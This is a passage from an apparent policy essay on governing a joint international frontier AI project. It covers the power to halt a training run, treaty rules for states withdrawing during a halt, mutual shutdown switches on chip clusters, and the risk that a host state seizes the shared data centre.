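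Perez offers some evidence that such practical limits are common. Two language models classified 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of them, though the exact share is uncertain because the classification was automated. Where a stop had been possible in principle, the missing element was mostly technical capacity for agents and physical harms, and legal or institutional authority for economic, social and informational harms. A frontier project is more likely to build agents than simple software, so technical capacity is probably the more relevant gap. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that a power to stop which nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". The project could test its own by pausing the run for an hour each month, which would take up about 0.14% of its computing time.

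### Leaving during a halt

A government that lost a vote could try to leave the project and resume the run alone. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires 12 months' notice to withdraw. During that year, the departing state must hand over its large clusters of AI chips or make them permanently unusable, under the supervision of the technical body and the Executive Council's members. Scher and colleagues also suggest that American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's clusters, so that either country could permanently shut down the other's clusters if the agreement broke down.

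A joint project could have a milder rule, because only the shared assets would be at stake. A state could leave after 12 months' notice but would have no right to the model, and the notice period would not run while a halt was in force. A government could object that this traps it in the project just when it disagrees most strongly, and it might refuse to join on such terms. Letting it take its share of the money and any chips outside the shared data centre would make the rule easier to accept, provided that those chips could not be used to restart the halted run.

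The host is again the hardest case, because it could declare that it had left, seize the building and wait for the others to respond. The treaty could require it to pay for the lost hardware, and its partners could stop supplying chips, staff and software updates. But the host might accept those losses if it expected the model to be valuable enough. The founding states would do better to choose a host that had few chips of its own and depended on the others for replacements, even if another country offered cheaper electricity.
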